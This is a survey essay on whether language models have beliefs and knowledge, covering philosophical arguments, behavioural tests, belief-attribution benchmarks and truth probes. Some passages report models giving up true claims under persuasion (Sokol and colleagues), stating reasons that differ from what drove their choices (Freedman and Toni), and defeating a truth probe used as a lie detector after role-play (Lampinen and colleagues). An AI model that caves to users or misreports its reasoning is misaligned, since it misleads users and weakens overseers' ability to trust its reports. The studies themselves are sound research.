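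Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, would deny that the model has even said that London is the capital. They argue that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models lack those intentions. To support the first premise, they describe Sita, who sees something stuck in a window and takes it for the flying kind of bat. She says, "A bat is stuck in the window." The object is actually the sports kind, and everyone else assumes she means that kind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge her statement false, which suggests that her intention helped determine what "bat" meant. "London" is also ambiguous, since there is another London in Ontario.

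One reply is that speakers can borrow meanings from their linguistic community. People talk about Aristotle without having had contact with him, and a model might refer to London in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that borrowing happens. For example, Sita might repeat a remark about a bat without knowing which kind of bat the first speaker meant. But they say the meaning of her report still depends on the first speaker's intentions.

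Their second premise is more open to objection. They argue that models trained only on text have no information about the things words refer to, and so can't intend to refer to them. Goldstein and Levinstein answer a similar argument by pointing out that cats are among the causes of text about cats, so a causal chain connects cats to the model. They add that a barometer can represent a storm without being caused by it, and that many current models learn from images as well as text.

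Meaningless outputs wouldn't show that a model has no beliefs. Someone who speaks no French can read French sentences aloud from a phonetic script, and they may not mean anything by what they say, but they still have beliefs. To argue from meaningless outputs to a lack of belief, Hattiangadi and Schoubye would need their premise that models lack intentions and similar attitudes, which is much of what is in dispute.

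They do accept that people can learn truths from a model's outputs. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) explains how the outputs can seem meaningful by treating conversations with chatbots as make-believe. On that account, the user who asks for the capital takes part in a fiction in which someone is answering, and can still learn from it that the capital is London.

### Whose beliefs are they?

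So far "the model" has meant the possible believer, but the term could refer to several things. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) compare candidates including the weights and architecture, the hardware, the model as it runs in one conversation, and the character it plays. They care about the question partly because of AI welfare. If something in an AI system can be harmed, people who want to protect it need to know what it is.

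Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describes what users talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs. The prefix lets him discuss behaviour that looks like it comes from belief without deciding whether the beliefs are real. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chalmers rejects the model itself as the believer for three reasons: it is an abstract object, it doesn't change during a conversation, and its behaviour varies too much between contexts. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman agree that its behaviour varies too much. The same weights may produce London as Britain's capital for one user, Edinburgh for another, and a novel for a third in which Britain is governed from Winchester. Goldstein and Lederman start from interpretationism and look for something whose behaviour can be predicted from a fairly simple and coherent set of beliefs and desires, without dividing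 the system too finely.

The hardware is no better a candidate. A server in New York may process one message in a conversation and a server in Texas the next, and one chip may serve several conversations at once.

The remaining candidate for the believer is the conversation, which philosophers have understood in two ways. On the virtual instance view, the believer is the model as it runs in one conversation, wherever the computation takes place. On the thread view, which Chalmers prefers, the believer can also survive a change of model partway through. Suppose that an app uses a fast model for the first two replies and a slower reasoning model to calculate the distance. On the thread view, a single believer accepts Edinburgh and then calculates from London. On the virtual instance view, there are two believers, and only the first changed its answer.

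The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that neither view identifies a lasting believer. He argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of text generation to the next, and that this is too little. Beckmann and Butlin reply that internal vectors also link the steps. The model stores these vectors as it processes each token and can use them at later steps. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 of these links (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier tokens), each carrying 128 numbers. When the model works out the distance, it can use both the word "London" and what it represented when it first gave that answer.

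This reply is less decisive than it looks from the numbers, because the same model could recompute all of those vectors from the transcript. But a different model would compute different vectors, so the argument gives some reason to prefer the virtual instance to the thread.

Beckmann and Butlin think characters also deserve serious consideration as the believer. Developers train models to play a consistent assistant, and researchers have found directions in activation space, called persona vectors, that correspond to different patterns of behaviour. The believer could therefore be a character in one conversation, or a character that the model plays across many. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that characters can be understood as having minds, and that a character can continue even when several models take turns to produce it.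 Accepting Edinburgh may be an isolated slip if the believer is the assistant across all of a model's conversations, but it is much stronger evidence about what the assistant believes if the believer is the assistant in this conversation alone.

These distinctions suggest that, in the London case, the weights know the capital is London while the character believes it is Edinburgh. This reading fits Ryle's distinction between capacity and tendency. An argument by the philosopher Grace Helton, which Goldstein and Levinstein discuss, also gives it some support. Helton holds that someone has a belief only if they can revise it in response to strong evidence. The weights stay fixed during a conversation, so what they store would not count as belief, but the activations respond to what the user says and so could contain beliefs.

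But Helton's argument also makes it harder to say that the weights know anything. If knowledge requires dispositional belief, as Rose and Schaffer think, and the weights can't have dispositional beliefs, then they can't have knowledge either. Someone who denies that knowledge requires belief can avoid this conclusion, but still has to explain why the weights know that London is the capital when an encyclopedia only records it.

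The proposal doesn't fit the conversation very well either. The character that accepts Edinburgh also gives the distance from London, so its own behaviour is inconsistent. The tendency to give way to users also depends on the weights as much as the ability to name the capital does. It is simpler to say that one thing, the model running in this conversation, can recall and use the fact about London but tends to stop asserting it when someone objects. Both descriptions predict that a new conversation would start with London again, so seeing this happen would give no reason to prefer two believers to one.

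## Behavioural tests: what models say and what they choose

Interpretationism ties belief to behaviour, so its supporters can test for beliefs without looking inside a model. Smolin and Wilder (2026) did this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They tested whether one hidden number, read as a model's degree of belief about a case, could predict its answers to 16 differently framed prompts about that case.

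### One number behind sixteen answers

The test used 500 cases from each of three domains. In the medical domain, the model gets the health profile of a real participant in a US survey and has to judge whether that person has chronic kidney disease. In the second domain, it reads the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which most players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and has to judge whether one suspect is a werewolf. In the third, it has to predict which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result.

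Three of the 16 prompts ask how likely the unknown is, with answers given as a number, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or as a choice between ranges. The other 13 ask for a decision. One asks only whether, for example, the patient should have a screening test, and the rest set terms for the decision. Some tell the model to screen if the probability of disease is at least one third. Some say that missing a sick patient is twice as bad as screening a healthy one. Others offer a bet that gains two points if the patient is ill and loses one point otherwise.

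These are all the same decision for anyone who wants the best average result. If the probability of disease is p, the bet gains 2p − (1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is above one third. The costs give the same threshold.

To predict decisions across the three framings, Smolin and Wilder used the formula

logit Pr(act) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)].

Here z is the hidden degree of belief, between 0 and 1, and τ is the threshold implied by the prompt. The logit of a probability x is the natural logarithm of its odds, log(x / (1 − x)). β sets how sharply choices respond to the distance between belief and threshold, and α is a general tendency towards or away from acting.

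Suppose z = 0.6 for some patient and τ = 1/3. The odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 for the belief and 0.5 for the threshold. The first is three times the second, so the two logits differ by log 3, or about 1.1. If α = 0 and β = 2, the right-hand side is about 2.2, which corresponds to odds of nine to one, so the model should recommend screening with probability 0.9. If z were equal to τ, the probability would be one half. A larger β brings the model closer to always recommending screening above the threshold and never below it.

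The formula has to be this simple for the test to mean much, because with a flexible enough formula, a single number could encode any pattern of answers. Smolin and Wilder therefore required that a higher z never make the model less likely to act. They also tried a more flexible curve and two hidden numbers instead of one, but neither improved the predictions.

In this main test, the researchers fitted the formula's constants separately for each prompt, using some of the cases. For each new case, they estimated z from the model's three likelihood answers and used it to predict the model's 13 decisions. They also did the reverse, predicting the likelihood answers from the decisions. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of differing answers in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation. The predictions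 were much less accurate for less capable models.

In a harder version of the test, Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on two domains and two framings, then predicted decisions in the third domain under the third framing. The predictions stayed accurate for the strongest models but became much worse for the weak ones.

Many of the weak models were inconsistent in the same way, needing a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in other terms. Such a model might put the chance of disease at 60% and still turn down a bet at two to one. Smolin and Wilder think it can still have a degree of belief that it converts inconsistently into numbers and decisions. The effect had largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model they examined for it. For the best models, the answer to one plain request for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance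 of all the other answers combined.

These results are good evidence that "belief" usefully summarises how strong models behave on such problems, but weaker evidence that the models believe anything. The earlier objection about the weather simulation also applies here, because a risk calculator that compares the probability of kidney disease with a threshold would fit the formula perfectly. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their findings and still doubt that the models have beliefs. Unlike the calculator, though, a language model applies the same pattern to werewolves and survey experiments without anyone having programmed it for either.

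The prompts also told the models to reason before answering, so a model could have written out a fresh estimate each time and applied the stated rule to it. In that case, z describes an estimate that the model can reliably reproduce, and the model need not have held any view about the patient before being asked. Since z can be consistently wrong, the test bears on belief rather than knowledge.

A further experiment, by Smolin and Wilder, bears on whether beliefs belong to the model or to the conversation. They had two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemma 3 12B, reason about the same case five separate times, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which reasoning the model had written. So conversations with the same weights had related but distinct degrees of belief, even when they began with identical information.

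### Choices and the reasons given for them

A model's stated probability may be a good guide to its decisions, but its stated reasons are a poorer guide. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, gave models pairs of options with trade-offs. For example, one drug might be high in efficacy and low in safety, and the other medium in both. Each drug had four attributes, and the model had to choose the drug that would help patients most over five years and name the attribute that mattered most. Other versions used public policies and software.

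Freedman and Toni used 400 training problems to estimate how much weight each model gave to each attribute. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.5 and safety a weight of 1, and drug A is two steps better on efficacy but one step worse on safety. Efficacy then contributes 3 in favour of A and safety 1 against it. The formula predicts that the model will choose A, and it identifies efficacy as the main reason for the choice.

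The formula correctly predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems, averaged over four families of small and medium-sized models. But the attribute a model named matched the inferred driver only 61.0% of the time. The models were not naming attributes at random. When Freedman and Toni replaced one of the drug attributes with an irrelevant one, such as the symmetry of the packaging, models named the irrelevant attribute in at most 0.3% of cases.

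The 61% figure probably understates the accuracy of the models' self-reports. Freedman and Toni inferred the driver from the choice the formula predicted rather than the choice the model made. When the prediction was wrong, about a fifth of the time, the inferred driver favoured the option the model had rejected, so a sensible reason for the actual choice would usually count as a mismatch. If nearly all the matches came from correctly predicted choices, the match rate among those choices was about three quarters (61.0/80.4). Many of the remaining mismatches occurred where the top two attributes contributed almost equally. When Freedman and Toni used the actual choices, the disagreement rate was 42% in such cases and 11% where one attribute clearly dominated.

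Some of the disagreement is real, though. In 314 cases where the stated and inferred drivers differed, Freedman and Toni removed one attribute at a time from the problem. Removing the inferred driver changed the model's choice in 59% of cases, compared with only 36% for the stated driver.

Freedman and Toni call this pattern "superficial belief", following the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who holds that belief consists of stable patterns in outward behaviour. They claim only a weak form of it, limited to the decision at hand. It is also unclear how much of what they measured is belief. A heavy weight on safety could mean that the model believes safe drugs help patients most, or that it prefers safe drugs.

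Their findings are compatible with Smolin and Wilder's, because the two studies tested different kinds of report. One was the model's stated probability that a patient has kidney disease, and the other was its explanation of what caused its own choice. People are also often wrong about what caused their choices.

### Giving way under argument

Smolin and Wilder never objected to an answer in their prompts, but Sokol and colleagues argued at length against five claims: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is round, that the Apollo astronauts reached the Moon, that evolution is true and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They were looking for core beliefs, by which they mean commitments that many other beliefs depend on. People tend to protect such commitments even when they can't answer an argument against them. The claim about Madrid is the least central of the five, since fewer other beliefs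 would have to change if it were false.

The experimenters appealed to friendship and trust, argued that a model cannot check its training data, used the model's earlier concessions against it, and criticised its habits of argument. They offered no evidence against any of the claims. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026, and got all sixteen to give in.

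Appeals to trust were enough to make the older models give in, typically within three to eight turns. Some accepted Barcelona as the capital of Spain after agreeing that they and the user were friends and that friends trust each other. Newer models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, resisted these appeals for longer but were more vulnerable to sceptical philosophy. They would concede that they couldn't validate their own reasoning without circularity, and then extend that concession to the particular claim under discussion. None of the models took the obvious option of admitting that the argument had no answer and keeping the claim anyway.

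Sokol and colleagues counted a model as giving way if it openly suspended judgement in just one reply across five conversations, even if it never endorsed the false claim. They don't report how often this happened, so their finding is consistent with the much milder one of Alnasser and colleagues, whose models usually kept their original claim. They also didn't test peripheral claims for comparison, so the models may have held on to central claims longer than they would have held on to peripheral ones.

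Sokol and colleagues also did not put people through the same arguments. A student who reads Descartes may sincerely agree to suspend judgement about arithmetic and then count her change correctly. The experiment recorded what the models said about 2 + 2, but did not test whether they would then add up a bill wrongly. GPT-4o did develop its new position, describing a flat Earth on which distant ships fade into haze, but Sokol and colleagues point out that a model could write the same description while merely supposing that the Earth is flat.

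Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, combined a behavioural test with an internal measurement to study how models respond when a user contradicts them. In a typical prompt, the user asserts that the capital of France is New York and then asks for the capital. The researchers copied the model's activations as it reasoned about its answer into a separate run, in which the model had to describe what each activation represented. They then subtracted the rate at which "New York" appeared in these descriptions from the rate for "Paris", so a positive score means that "Paris" appeared more often.

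With no false claim in the prompt, the median score was 0.45 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.61 for Llama-3.3-70B. A bare assertion of the false claim lowered it to −0.35 in Gemma and 0.21 in Llama. Gemma's score also depended on the source cited for the claim. It was −0.22 for an anonymous Reddit post and −0.40 for *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The scores tended to agree with the models' final answers. When the researchers strengthened the activations for the losing answer, the balance between the two answers moved in the intended direction in 67% to 85% of trials, depending on the model and task, compared with 50% expected by chance.

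This study mostly supports the idea that beliefs guide what models do. What the user says changes an internal state, which affects the answer. But Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define a belief as a representation that guides the response, whether or not the model holds it to be true. Telling Gemma to treat the user as absolutely authoritative lowered the score to −0.49, further than citing *Britannica* did, even though an instruction to defer is not evidence about France. The score may reflect what the model is going along with as much as what it believes.

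A model can be coherent across framings and still be easily persuaded by arguments. Smolin and Wilder kept the information about a case fixed and varied the question, while Sokol and colleagues kept the claim fixed and added arguments. If an argument lowers a model's z for the kidney patient from 0.6 to 0.2, with the same threshold and constants as before, the probability that it recommends screening falls from 0.9 to 0.2. Its stated probability also falls, and it becomes likely to refuse the bet. The model remains perfectly coherent because z predicts all its answers both before and after the argument.

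The repeated-reasoning experiment shows that z can move in this way. Likelihood answers generally predicted decisions better when both followed the same piece of reasoning than when they followed different pieces, so the reasoning had shifted them together.

An argument might instead change only what the model says, as seems to happen in the London conversation. To tell the two possibilities apart, a researcher could argue with a model and then give it the full set of differently framed prompts. If its decisions changed along with its statements, the argument would have changed the belief. Neither Smolin and Wilder nor Sokol and colleagues ran this test.

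### Reporting what someone else believes

Other tests measure whether models correctly handle the words "know" and "believe" when people use them. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions in 13 tasks. In one task, the user writes "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?", where p is a claim, and the model can answer yes, no or undeterminable. The right answer is yes whether or not the claim is true. The models in this first study answered yes for 92.1% of true claims but only 54.4% of false ones.

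James Zou, one of the researchers, gave an everyday example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief*. A user tells ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what percentage he believes they use. The model explains that this is a myth instead of answering 10%.

The researchers later extended the study to 24 models. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released from May 2024 onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, and older models were 38.6% less likely. When the question was about another person's belief, such as what Mary believes, the newer models' accuracy fell by only 1.6% if the belief was false, compared with 15.5% for the older models.

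Even the newer models among the 24 that Suzgun and colleagues tested are old by now. OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek's R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B all date from 2024 or early 2025. Models have since improved a great deal on at least one related test, in which they answer several kinds of question about what other people believe and know. The highest score for getting every kind right was 12.3 in 2023, by GPT-4. The LessWrong post *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* gives 67.4 for GPT-5.5 and 87.5 for people. That is a different task, though, so the improvement doesn't show that the gap on KaBLE has closed.

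A model that can report Mary's false belief may fail to report the user's because it confuses attributing a belief with checking a fact. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a researcher who did not take part in the study, suggested this explanation in Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify*. Nguyen and Salim (2026) tested it on ten open models in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, repeating the KaBLE task with 18 different expressions in place of "I believe".

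The size of the gap in accuracy between true and false claims depended heavily on the wording. With "believe", accuracy was 28 points higher for true claims than for false ones. The gap was 50 points with "I vaguely remember" and 49 with "I am certain". With "I seriously doubt", it reversed, and accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims. The reversal makes sense if the models were judging the claim instead of reporting the user's attitude to it. A false claim deserves doubt, so a model checking the facts would readily agree that the user doubts it.

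Nguyen and Salim also looked at the models' written reasoning. In 43% of sampled responses, the model mainly checked whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, these responses were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the other responses. Because this is only a correlation, they then added instructions that either required fact-checking or forbade it.

| Expression | Accuracy on false claims, no added instruction | Fact-checking required | Fact-checking forbidden |
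|---|---|---|---|
| "believe", "think", "suppose", "am certain" (average) | 48.3% | 37.2% | 80.7% |
| "vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 62.0% |
| "am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 81.5% |
| "seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 80.6% |

Most of the failures with "believe" and similar verbs therefore came from the models doing the wrong task, and they could often do the right one when told to. In Ryle's terms, they had the capacity to do it but not the tendency. Even with the instruction, the models gave the wrong answer for about a fifth of the false claims. Nguyen and Salim didn't test closed frontier models, such as the latest from OpenAI and Anthropic, which may behave differently.

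Other evidence suggests that models respond to the choice of verb. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), a study of 41 open models, found that they, like people, attribute false beliefs more often when the prompt uses "thinks", a verb that doesn't imply that what follows is true.

These results don't settle whether models have beliefs of their own. A model that fails to report a user's belief may still have beliefs, just as a three-year-old has plenty of beliefs before she can work out that someone else is mistaken. If Nguyen and Salim are right, a model often fails on KaBLE because its own assessment of the claim interferes with its answer. Passing proves little either, because a program a few lines long could recognise the pattern "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" and answer yes every time.

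### Moore's paradox

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". The sentence isn't a contradiction, because it can rain without the speaker believing it. The usual explanation is that someone who asserts a claim presents herself as believing it, so the first half of the sentence conveys a belief that the second half denies.

In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether 11 open models and Claude Haiku 5.5 recognise the problem. The models read statements by a speaker called Robin and judged whether they made sense. For each of 200 claims, Robin either added "but I don't believe that", added something harmless ("but that's okay") or contradicted herself ("but it isn't"). Overall, the models accepted the harmless sentences most often, Moore's sentences less often and the contradictions least often.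 People rank them in the same order.

The models' judgements held up when the wording changed and depended on what Robin was doing, so the models were not just reacting to a familiar string of words. In one version, a teacher asks Robin to read out the sentence on her worksheet and add a comment. She reads "The side gate is closed" and adds "but I don't believe that". This is reasonable, because reading a sentence aloud doesn't commit her to it. In this setting, the models' acceptance of Moore's sentence rose by 53 points when they reasoned first and by 40 when they did not. Their acceptance of the harmless sentences rose by only 6 and 15 points.

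These results would fit a model that understands the link between asserting and believing. Zheng and colleagues then tested the link more directly by separating what a speaker would say from what a listener would conclude. They described Robin in 12 situations and asked each model how likely she was to say various things in each. Separately, they told the model what Robin had said and asked which situations she might be in. A listener who works out what Robin means by considering what she would say in each situation should give answers that match the first set.

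Most of the models gave answers that didn't match. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a claim is true but believes it is false, like someone who has read the safety report on a glass walkway and still expects the glass to break. Most of the models predicted that she would call the claim false and would not use Moore's sentence. But when told that she had used it, they listed this situation among the likely ones. Mismatches in this direction became more common when the models reasoned first. Across the four model families, they affected 2% to 34% of the relevant situations without reasoning and 27% to 58% with it.

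Zheng and colleagues suspect that the models recall and apply a rule about Moore's paradox without working out what the speaker must believe. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning. This reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so the mismatched ratings are stronger evidence. However, all the ratings concern Robin, so the experiment doesn't test whether the models believe their own assertions.

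## Internal measurements: facts a model encodes but does not express

Nobody can inspect Kate's memory to check whether it still contains the date of Elizabeth's death, but researchers can attempt something similar with a language model. They record the model's activations as it processes a question and a proposed answer, train a linear probe on them to separate right answers from wrong ones, and compare the probe's accuracy with that of the model's own answers. If the probe does better, the model seems to have hidden knowledge, meaning facts that its outputs don't show.

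### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

This comparison needs a measure of knowledge that applies equally to the probe and to the model's outputs. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, proposed one based on ranking. They collect many candidate answers to a question, give each a score, and count how often a correct answer scores higher than an incorrect one:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer).

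Suppose the question is which city is the capital of the United Kingdom. The correct candidates are "London" and "London, England", and the incorrect ones are "Edinburgh", "Manchester" and "Cardiff". Pairing each correct answer with each incorrect one gives six pairs. If the scores rank the candidates London, Edinburgh, "London, England", Manchester, Cardiff, only the pair of "London, England" and Edinburgh is in the wrong order. K, the fraction of pairs in the right order, is then 5/6, or about 0.83. A model has full knowledge of the question if K is 1.

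K depends on whether it is computed from external or internal scores. External scores use only the probabilities the model gives to output tokens. Gekhman and colleagues tried three: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Internal scores can also use activations, and theirs came from a linear probe. They define a model as having hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by more than a small margin. They could not test every possible external score, so a better one might still shrink the gap.

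They tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model, had another language model mark them, and added the recorded correct answer if it was missing. The probe, which they trained on separate questions, gave a higher K than any external score for every model and every type of question. K was 40% higher on average (for example, 0.84 instead of 0.60). The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

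One of the questions was which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. These are Gemma's scores:

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of calling it "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
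| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Gemma was better at recognising the right answer than at producing it, and the "True" score was the best external score throughout the study. "Full knowledge" requires only that the probe put every pair in the right order. In the table, the probe did this while giving even "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being correct.

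For 7% to 9% of questions, depending on how strictly one counts, the model never gave the recorded correct answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked that answer above every wrong candidate. This ranking doesn't look like a side effect of the probe's training. The correct answers it was trained on were ones the model had given as its first choice, so a probe that only favoured likely answers would have ranked these unlikely ones near the bottom.

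This hidden knowledge is hard to use. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. Adding the recorded answer to the samples raised it to 32.0%, but that requires already knowing the answer.

### Other explanations for the gap

Some facts that a model seems not to express may be visible in its output probabilities. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 conclusions and asked whether each followed from a set of premises. Half of them did, but the model always answered yes, so its accuracy was 50%.

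A probe on the model's activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen valid conclusion scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. But the model's preference for "yes" over "no" also separated them, with an AUC of 0.89. The preference was usually stronger for valid conclusions, but it was strong enough that the model answered yes to all conclusions, valid or invalid. Moving the cut-off for a yes by a single number, fitted on other problems, raised accuracy to 81%. Including four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. In a model with 8 billion weights, the probe's AUC was only 0.008 higher than the yes-no preference's.

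Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier researchers called hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. Their explanation, a general bias towards "True", doesn't carry over easily to *Inside-Out*, because K depends only on how the answers to a question are ranked. A bias that raises every score equally leaves the ranking unchanged, so it can't explain why the probe ranked the answers better.

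They also found that when models wrote out their own conclusions, ten features of the visible text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as a probe did. The answers in *Inside-Out* are mostly short names, which can contain fewer such clues.

Another possibility is that the model can state the fact only in the right context. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), including several of the *Inside-Out* researchers, tested this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* without looking at activations. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. They count a fact as encoded if the model can usually supply it when given the original passage up to where the fact appears. They count it as known if the model can usually answer each of four questions about it, two of which run in reverse (which band played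 its first gig at the Boardwalk?).

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall 25% to 33%. Across the models tested, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model encoded but couldn't recall directly. Part of the gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds at one of two tasks, but as known only if it succeeds on all four questions. Still, on multiple-choice questions, the models recognised the answers to reverse questions as well as the answers to forward ones, even though they produced the reverse answers less often. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may often elicit facts that seem readable only from activations.

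Similar gaps appear outside factual recall. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) examines models that grade summaries. Probes on the models' activations usually agreed with expert ratings better than the models' own grades did. But the researchers fitted the probes to expert ratings, so part of the probes' advantage may come from learning how the experts grade.

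### Truth probes

A truth probe scores whole statements instead of ranking answers to a question. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small classifier on models' activations for true and false statements. *LUMOS* (2026) applies the same method to multiple-choice questions by taking the option with the highest truth score as the model's answer. Collin Burns and colleagues searched without labels for a pattern in the activations that took opposite values for a claim and its denial.

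Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then reported that a model's activations for true and false statements separate along a single direction. A linear probe's list of numbers defines a direction in the space of possible activations, and a statement scores higher the further its activations lie along it. Marks and Tegmark found that such a direction also separated true from false statements on other subjects, including some negated statements.

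Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, the philosophers who proposed the four conditions for belief-like representations, objected that a probe might track something merely correlated with truth. They found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed on negated statements. A probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" might learn only whether the city and the country go together. It would then also classify "The city of Paris is not in France" as true. Other properties also correlate with truth, such as being widely accepted or common in the training text. Training a probe without labels doesn't solve the problem, because a claim and its denial usually aren't both widely accepted, just as they aren't both true.

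The wording of the statements can't explain all of the probes' success. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares Marks and Tegmark's probes with classifiers that use only the words of each statement. When trained on ordinary and negated statements about cities and tested on negated statements about Spanish words, the word-only classifier did no better than chance, while the probes were right 96% and 99% of the time on two sizes of Llama-2.

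In the same comparison, probes trained on claims that one number is larger than another did poorly on "smaller than" claims. They were right only 7% of the time in the 13-billion-weight model, far worse than guessing, and 55% of the time in the 70-billion-weight model, only slightly better than guessing. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that failures on negation depend more on the language model than on the probe. The difference between the two Llama models is consistent with that.

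Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that a probe's accuracy depends on the layer too. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, probes trained on simple statements about cities were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4. But in layers 4 to 10 they classified almost all true negated statements as false and almost all false ones as true. By the middle layers they classified both simple and negated statements accurately. A researcher would therefore conclude from an early layer alone that Levinstein and Herrmann were right, but might conclude from a later layer alone that they were wrong.

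### Across topics and through a conversation

Even in later layers, a truth direction doesn't work for every subject, but it can work for more than one. At layer 25, a probe that Poulis and colleagues trained on one-step sums worked well on simple statements about cities, with an average AUC of 0.96. This suggests that the model represents truth in arithmetic and geography in partly the same way.

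Probes generalized less well on counting. The researchers trained one on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France", followed by two cities, and tested it on lists of five. Its AUC was only 0.57, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the information was available but in a different direction. Adding the question "Is the following correct?" also changed the direction. For simple factual statements, the new direction was almost at right angles to the original in some layers.

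A truth direction can also reverse during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained probes on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples of opposite answers, the probes' readings reversed. Perhaps the probes had learned which answer was expected rather than which was true. The researchers therefore added opposite-day prompts to the probes' training data, so that the probes had to identify the factual answer in both settings.

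They then replayed a scripted conversation in which the model appears to endorse the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The new probe still worked on general science questions, but on questions about chakras it scored the false answers as more factual than the true ones. The model's own accuracy on those questions fell from 78% to zero, so the probe, used as a lie detector, would not have flagged the false answers. The probe's scores changed much less after openly fictional science-fiction stories.

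Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role and had not changed its beliefs. In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the probe's readings switched back and forth with the speaker. It would be strange for a single believer's beliefs to switch like this. But if the believer is a character that the model plays, the probe might be reading each character's beliefs in turn.

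### Truth, recall and self-judgement

Many of these results make sense if probes respond to what the model is doing with a claim. They may, for example, detect recall. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out that a model may link Barack Obama with Chicago, which can help it say correctly that he worked there but can also lead it to say wrongly that he was born there.

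To find errors of this second kind, they blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In Llama-3-8B, methods for detecting errors had AUCs of 0.86 to 0.93 when the error had little to do with the name. The AUCs were only 0.48 to 0.69 when a strong association with the name had produced the error, so the methods were poor at distinguishing recall of a misleading association from recall of a fact.

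A probe may also detect whether the model accepts its own answer. Acceptance usually matches correctness, because models tend to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, looked for cases where a model accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one. For example, a model might calculate 14 × 14 as 197 and then, when asked, confidently say that this is correct.

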